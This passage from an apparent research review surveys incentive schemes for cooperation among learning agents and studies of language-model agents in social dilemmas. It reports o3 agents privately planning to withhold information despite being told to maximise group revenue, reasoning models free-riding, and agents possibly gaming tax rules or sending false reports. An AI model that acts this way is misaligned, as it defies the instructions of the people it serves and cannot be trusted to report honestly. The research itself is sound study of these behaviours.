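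The two-player Clean Up tests are weak evidence for the planner, because ordinary selfish PPO also came close to the best result on the smaller map. In the five-player test, which used a larger map where apples regrew slowly, the planner's groups did better than PPO and two earlier methods for social dilemmas. Hua and colleagues show this as learning curves without listing the final scores. In one recorded episode, one agent cleaned full-time, two divided their time between cleaning and picking, and two only picked apples. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and paid the cleaner.

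A planner like this needs data on everything, and the researchers want to improve its central design and the amount of computing it needs. Taxed agents may also learn to exploit the rules. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) says that the AI Economist, an earlier system in which a planner learned tax schedules for a simulated economy, led to strategic responses called "tax gaming". The proofs for LOPT do little to rule this out, because they assume that the other agents' behaviour is fixed.

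### Agents that pay one another

Without a planner, the agents who benefit have to reward the helpers themselves. The simplest way to allow this is gifting (Lupu and Precup, 2020), which gives each agent an extra action that rewards another agent. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues explain why agents have trouble learning to use such an action. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over several episodes, but a standard algorithm credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. The giver therefore learns from the reward it gave up but not from the gift's later benefits.

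Their own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an ordinary policy for choosing actions and a separate incentive function. The incentive function sets how much the agent pays each of the others, based on what the agent observes and what the others do. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy using that total.
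3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first one.

To make the last adjustment, the agent calculates how its payments changed the others' policies. This requires either access to their learning or a model of it built from their observations, actions and rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also report near-optimal results in Escape Room and a near-optimal division of labour in Clean Up. In later tests, Hua and colleagues found the method, LIO, unstable in Escape Room. In two-player Clean Up, it failed to learn efficient policies once agents could turn around.

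Escape Room is also an easy case for the payer, who can earn 10 units by paying another player slightly more than 1 to pull the lever. In the mushroom game, each co-player gets only 0.75 from a blue mushroom, so a co-player who pays more than 1 for it alone would lose overall. Two co-players could split a payment of 1.1 and keep 0.2 each, but the other two would keep their full 0.75 without paying. Each co-player would therefore prefer that the others pay. This problem is called second-order free-riding, because the incentive meant to solve the dilemma is itself a public good.

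Freezing makes the problem worse. With SocialJax's digestion times and mushrooms 4 steps apart, at least three players have to contribute. With the digestion times given by Agapiou and colleagues and mushrooms 8 steps apart, all four players have to contribute.

LIO could avoid the problem artificially. The payer's cost affects only its incentive function, with a weight the researchers choose, and isn't deducted from the reward that trains its policy. If the weight is below 0.75, a unit received costs the giver less than 0.75, so a lone payer can come out ahead. The designer would then be subsidizing a payment that the group could not fund itself.

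Players also need to know whom to pay. In the mushroom game, a player receives its reward of 0.75 even when it can't see who ate the mushroom, and a list of everyone's movements wouldn't show which mushroom a distant player had reached.

### Payments that adjust to changing rewards

A payment that works at first may fail if the size of the rewards changes. In an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, calculate that the token must be worth at least 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and at least 5 if all the payoffs become five times as large.

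DRIVE sets payments from differences in reward. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours the reward it just received. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3, this effectively swaps their payoffs. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number.

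The researchers tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in an apple-harvesting game with twelve. They ran each method 20 times, first with constant rewards and then with rewards that grew steadily, faded towards zero, jumped in steps or oscillated.

With constant rewards, MATE performed about as well as DRIVE, and slightly better in the harvesting game. With changing rewards, MATE maintained its performance only in the harvesting game, and only when rewards grew steadily. In all other cases it did worse, sometimes falling below agents with no incentives. LIO maintained its performance in four-player Coins but did much worse in the other games. DRIVE's performance changed little, apart from brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero.

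In the mushroom game, DRIVE would probably favour eating blue mushrooms. Suppose each agent has been averaging 0.1 units per step, all five are neighbours, and only agents that have just received a reward send requests. An agent that eats a red mushroom gets 1 unit, receives replies of −0.9 and ends up with 0.1. If it eats a blue one, the others each report a reward of 0.75, and it gets 0.65 from the exchange.

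But the same rule makes the learning signal much noisier. When one agent eats red, each of the four bystanders gains 0.9 units without acting, so a mushroom worth 1 unit adds 3.7 to the agents' combined training rewards. If neighbours are only the agents in view, as in the harvesting game, a player that eats blue out of sight gets no payment.

DRIVE also depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false replies and impose undeserved penalties on its neighbours. If no agents take part, they all go back to ordinary selfish learning.

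### Contracts, and how to find the right price

A binding contract can deal with second-order free-riding by making everyone pay. In 2022, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proposed formal contracts for learning agents. In the one-choice version of the mushroom game, a contract might require each player to pay 0.3 units to anyone who helps.

Once three of the five players are bound by a contract to help, the other two do better by not signing, as in Schelling's analysis. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign removes that option. Each player gets 3 units if everyone signs, but only 1 unit, the payoff when nobody helps, if anyone refuses. The contract still needs someone to enforce it and a reliable record of who ate what.

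The parties also have to agree on a price. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a simpler case, with one agent that acts and one "principal" that bears the consequences and can offer payments. In the simulation, the agent moves along a line towards a goal and has three actions: a fast one that pollutes heavily, a slow one that pollutes less, and a detour that removes pollution but leaves the agent worse off. The agent cares only about reaching the goal quickly, and all the harm from pollution falls on the principal.

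Without payments, the agent mostly chose the fast action, pollution built up and welfare was low. Helou then had the principal pay a fixed subsidy for each detour, set to cover the agent's private cost. The agent began to take detours early in each episode, so average welfare rose and less pollution was left at the end. The payment adds nothing to welfare, because the principal loses what the agent gains. Helou plots these results but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

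This is good evidence that a crude subsidy can change what a selfish agent learns, but the model leaves out most of what makes the mushroom game difficult. There is only one learner, and the principal bears all the harm, so it has good reason to pay and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to contribute. The subsidy also stays the same when there is little pollution left to remove, which could lead the agent to take detours that are no longer worthwhile.

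Helou also describes a method for finding the smallest payment that works. The principal offers a fixed amount for an action over a batch of episodes and counts how often the agent takes it. It lowers the next offer if the agent usually takes the action and raises it otherwise. If the price of a blue mushroom is between 0 and 3 units, ten batches narrow it to a range of about 0.003. Because the search measures the payment the agent requires, it would include what the agent loses by being frozen, without a separate calculation. Once the principal knows the prices, it learns which actions to pay for.

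Helou proves that welfare per episode approaches the best possible level over time, but the simulation tests only the fixed subsidy. The proof assumes that the agent learns to respond nearly optimally to the offers, so it doesn't cover an agent that turns down good offers to push up the price. Helou notes that other researchers have begun to study this kind of manipulation. The method also needs a separate price for every action in every state, and a map of mushrooms has far too many states for that.

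Helou reports that Ivanov and colleagues developed a method in 2024 in which a principal and an agent take turns improving their strategies, and that extensions to several agents reduced the dilemma in a version of the game Coins.

### Norms and punishment

Groups can also punish harmful behaviour. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets agents learn from a public record of who punished whom and in what situation, while their rewards stay private. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts from the scene whether the group would punish the other agent in view. The agent then gets an extra internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't.

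The internal reward avoids second-order free-riding by giving each agent a motive to punish instead of leaving punishment to others.

The researchers tested the method in Allelopathic Harvest, where berries grow faster if most are the same colour, and in a version of Clean Up where the group has to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove. Over 20 training runs of the first game and 10 of the second, the agents coordinated better and earned more on average than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties they received. The total amount of punishment stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents punished and when.

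When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, they did better than ordinary learners but worse than they did with a public record. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a while, because otherwise earnings rose early in training and then fell. This was possibly because once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped labelling it as disapproved.

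A group can also settle on the wrong norm. In Allelopathic Harvest, half the agents preferred red berries and half green, yet some groups ended up planting mostly blue ones, which no agent preferred. The method strengthens whatever pattern happens to appear early in training.

Misbehaviour is easy to see in both test games because agents take on the colour of the work they last did and turn grey when they eat. The mushroom game would need a similar marker for what each player last ate, and a way to punish one player at a time. Even then, the norm might not favour green and blue mushrooms.

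### Learning a reward from group outcomes

In two studies from 2026, no agent has to pay for the incentives, because the designer gives every agent a new reward learned from the group's performance.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) starts with 500 episodes of random play in which two agents share a tree with 16 apples. Halfway through each episode, the researchers remove some apples. They rank the episodes by resilience, a score for how well the group withstands and recovers from the loss. The score is based on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and how long agents go without food. They then fit a reward function that gives higher totals to the more resilient episodes, and train new agents on that reward plus 1 unit for each apple eaten.

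In each of the 500 test episodes, the researchers removed apples, later slowed regrowth for a while, and then made one agent move at random. The new agents ate the last apple, which ends all regrowth, in 13.2% of these episodes. They also ate more apples in total than agents trained with standard methods. A larger test with four agents and three trees gave the following results over 50 episodes.

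| Training | Apples eaten | Average length in steps (maximum 2,000) | Episodes where agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward plus own apples | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 |
| PPO on own apples | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 |
| Random actions | 14.5 | 760 | 50 |

The evidence that the method increases resilience is weaker. The improvement over PPO was not significant with four agents, and with two agents the method did not significantly beat QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams. The researchers chose their reward from 27 configurations, and the best one relied on hand-designed features. Some rewards based only on resilience made agents so cautious that they left apples uneaten. The method also requires a full view of the game and advance knowledge of when the disruption begins.

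Caftory and colleagues likewise learn a shared reward by comparing whole episodes on measures such as total reward, equality, or how rarely agents attack each other. They report that agents moved towards whichever goal they chose for them, but they tested this only in an apple-harvesting game. One version of the method labels every agent's behaviour by how well the group did, so an agent that free-rides in a good episode gets the same label as the agents that contributed. The reward model therefore needs many episodes to distinguish free-riders from contributors.

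### Paying for something nobody has tried

An agent can learn from a payment only after it has taken the action that earns it. Selfish groups in SocialJax ate about four blue mushrooms per episode, so agents paid for eating them should receive the payment often enough to learn from it.

Clean Up is harder, because apples grow only if several agents clean at once. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, each episode begins with a dirty river and no apples, so there is no reward to tax and no money to pay the first cleaners unless the bank carries some over from an earlier episode. A planner with outside funds could pay for every act of cleaning from the start.

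A temporary payment for eating green mushrooms would help show why selfish agents avoid them. With SocialJax's digestion times and mushrooms 4 steps apart, a little under 1 unit per green mushroom would make green as good as red immediately. Researchers could add this payment for part of training and then remove it. If the agents kept eating green and earned more for themselves than groups that had never received the payment, they had avoided green because they hadn't discovered a better policy. If they gradually returned to red and earned more individually by doing so, the agents' original incentives were the problem, and the payment would have to be permanent.

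## Language-model agents when helping does not pay

In a language-model agent, a program describes the game to a large language model in words and carries out the action the model replies with. Researchers can therefore tell the agent what blue mushrooms do, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error has to eat some to find out. The text the model learned to predict, and its later training to follow instructions and be helpful, influence how it plays. Its network usually stays the same during play, so it adapts only through the notes and records of earlier moves in its prompt.

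Failing to discover a useful act should therefore matter less for these agents than for reinforcement learners, while habits and instructions should matter more. They also aren't self-interested agents in the earlier sense, because their points are just numbers in the prompt and don't train them. A model may aim for its own points, the group's, or something else. If nobody has told it which to aim for, keeping its points isn't a mistake.

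An agent may decline to help because it would lose points or time, because it would gain nothing, or because it misunderstands the game. An agent that eats a blue mushroom both loses points or time and gains nothing. Experiments with language models can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of gaining nothing.

### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which helping costs nothing and earns the helper nothing. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, starting with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each, and it earns $10,000 in game money for each task it completes. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and everyone can see who holds what.

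The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A script that always asked for what it needed, sent what others asked for and submitted finished tasks completed 204 tasks. The table gives each model's result as a percentage of that total, averaged over five runs. It also covers two other versions, one in which the program took over the asking and one in which it took over the answering.

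| Model | Normal game | Program asks for the agents | Program answers for the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the program guaranteed that requests would be answered, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. It did badly when the only uncertainty was whether agents would share. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even with guaranteed help, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do the task well.

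The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. The better, automated requests should have helped it, but its score fell from 50% to 17%. In the normal game, it had sent 95% as many truthful answers as it received requests. The automation must have changed how the agents behaved, perhaps by flooding them with messages, so 17% is a poor measure of o3-mini's usual willingness to share. GPT-5-mini's score is a poor measure for the same reason.

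The agents also wrote private notes before acting. About 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's contained none. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues consider bargaining a poor fit for a game where sharing carries no penalty. But a selfish agent that needs others' information might expect to get more of it by trading, so withholding could make sense over 20 rounds. Withholding still contradicts the instruction, and ten copies of o3 bargaining with one another completed only 34 tasks.

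Paying the sender $1,000 per piece raised o3's total to about 100 tasks, compared with about 63 when the prompt spelled out the best policy instead. For GPT-5-mini, the instructions raised the total from 79 to about 157, more than the 137 it reached with the payment. The payment is 10% of a task's value, which Yadav and colleagues call small, but a task that needs four new pieces could generate $4,000 in payments.

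They also conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, because the correlation between the two was close to zero across the eight models. But eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, positive or negative.

### When helping takes time

When turns are limited, helping others leaves an agent fewer turns for its own task, much as digestion takes up a helper's time in the mushroom game. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with tasks of their own could also do favours for others. With 15 turns per task, the favour rate was 86%. It fell to 43% with 8 turns and to zero with 4, although the agents still completed 98% of their own tasks.

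When the researchers told agents to help if possible, the helping rate rose to 87% with the same four turns. The agents had already been able to help, so the drop came from how they ranked helping against their own work. This ranking isn't necessarily selfish, because an agent with an assigned task and little time has good reason to finish it first.

### When helping costs points

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which each of four players gets 100 points to keep or contribute. The game doubles contributions and splits them equally among all four, so a contributor loses 50 points and the other three gain 150 in total. The others gain three times what the contributor loses, the same ratio as for eating blue instead of red when freezing carries no penalty.

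They compared ordinary models with related reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Each model made the choice 100 times, each time in a one-round game.

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
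| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 99 | the same with extended thinking | 93 |

The reasoning models that kept their points made the best choice for a player that wants only points for itself, but the prompt gave them no goal. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. In one five-step example, the model's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Reasoning may have lowered cooperation partly by leading the model to fill in the missing goal.

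A fixed concern for others can't explain o1's choices. In another of the games, where a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none, o1 gave away 42 on average. The partner gains only one point for each point the player gives up, so an agent that weighs others' points against its own would give only if it valued them at least as much. Such an agent would also contribute to the public good, where others gain three points for each one it loses. A habit of splitting things evenly fits better, as does an aversion to unequal outcomes, since a lone contributor ends up with less than the others.

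When the game was repeated for ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These are presumably the group's total gains over its starting points, which can be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. GPT-4o's weights did not change between rounds, but its prompt in later rounds included the other agents' earlier choices.

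In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could contribute up to 20 tokens to its group, and the group's total contributions grew by 60% before being split equally among its members. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes. Everyone earns 52 tokens per round if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody contributes. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

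| Model | Average contribution | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
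| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models contributed less, but free-riding was common only in the two o1 models and in the single run of o3-mini at high effort. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half its tokens. Contributions also don't fully measure welfare. In the high-effort run, o3-mini agents contributed more than o1-mini agents but earned less, probably because each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

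Misreading the game can also make an agent more generous. One of Llama's explanations was that a larger contribution would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". On its own, this reasoning is wrong, because in a full group the contributor gets back less than a quarter of each token. The same explanation added that other players might reward a big contributor, which could be right. Llama's high contributions therefore aren't clear evidence that it was willing to lose points for the group.

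### Good intentions and poor play

Some agents fail because they play badly. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents harvest a shared resource such as fish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe smaller models as consistently depleting it despite good intentions. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way helped them sustain the resource, so part of the problem was that they hadn't thought through the consequences.

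In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), small language models without extra training scored zero in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. They probably couldn't play the games, because an agent scores in Commons Harvest just by eating an apple, which even a selfish agent would do. The Clean Up score alone could also mean that no agent was willing to clean.

Guo and colleagues tested the newest models in this literature in OpenSocialJax, where agents must again discover hidden rules. In the cleaning game, agents combine two tools in order, and only 7 of the 16 combinations have any effect. Teams of five copies of the same model played on three maps, with up to 400 steps per round. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning well. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned and earned less in later rounds.

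Every agent lost out by cleaning, but the agents probably added to the decline by misreading their results. They saw only their own apple scores, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents credited a good round to their harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that made it possible. One agent concluded that it could rely on the others to clean. That reasoning fails in a team of identical models, because the other four are likely to reach the same conclusion.

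In the mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 was the cooperative agent that kept the apples growing, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself. Guo and colleagues interpret this difference as the agent's loss from cooperating. But to measure that loss, they would need to know what the agent would have earned if it had stopped cleaning while its partners played as before. If no other agent had taken over the cleaning, the apples might have stopped growing, so cleaning could have been its best selfish choice, just as eating green can be for an agent among red-eaters.

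In the apple orchard, helping became useless. Claude Opus 5.5 at first left apples to regrow, but in the mixed team it soon stopped, correctly writing in one of its notes that "apples held back mostly go to others". Even teams of only Claude Opus 5.5 stripped the orchard in every round, though much later than other teams.

### Famous games and the wording of prompts

Public goods games and the Prisoner's Dilemma appear in many textbooks, so a model may repeat an answer from its training data instead of working one out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told agents in the first line of the prompt that they were in a public goods game. In groups where cooperation collapsed, agents used Nash equilibrium to justify their choices 32 percentage points more often than in groups where it grew. The explanations alone don't show whether the agents were reciting game theory or applying it correctly.

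Li and Shirado didn't name their games, but a model could still recognise the standard payoffs. They also hid the number of rounds, partly because models may have read that cooperation is best in repeated play. OpenSocialJax draws its hidden rules from tens of millions of combinations, so no model could have memorised the right tools. But a model could have read about Clean Up and its free-riding problem, which have been in published papers for years.

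How much a model cooperates also depends on the game's design and wording. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's trials, but gave about 72% of its tokens in the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where contributing returned less. The second game had repeated rounds, a choice of amounts and the prospect of rewards, and any of these could explain the difference. Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved much as before.

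These findings are weak evidence about models that the researchers didn't test. The comparisons of ordinary and reasoning models used systems from 2024 and early 2025. OpenSocialJax includes newer models but doesn't compare them with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning still reduces cooperation.

### Language models and mushrooms

No published study appears to have put language-model agents in the mushroom game. Willis and colleagues, like the others who studied it, used reinforcement learning. Language models have played related games since at least 2024, when *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* placed them in Melting Pot's apple-harvesting game, told them the rules and instructed some groups to be cooperative.

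The mushroom game would suit language-model agents well because its payoffs are easy to state and change. If red mushrooms gave no reward and blue ones took no time to digest, eating blue would neither benefit nor disadvantage the eater, like sharing information in the game by Yadav and colleagues. Researchers could then restore the 1-unit reward for red and the digestion time separately to see which stops agents from helping. Asking each agent beforehand what every colour does would catch misreadings. Renaming the colours and changing the numbers would guard against memorised answers, since the rules are in public papers and code.

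Each version should also run with prompts that tell the agent to pursue its own total, pursue the group's total, or give it no goal. The group goal would test whether a model helps out of habit. When mushrooms are so close together that freezing takes more from the group's total than a blue mushroom adds, a model that kept choosing blue would look cooperative but make the group worse off.
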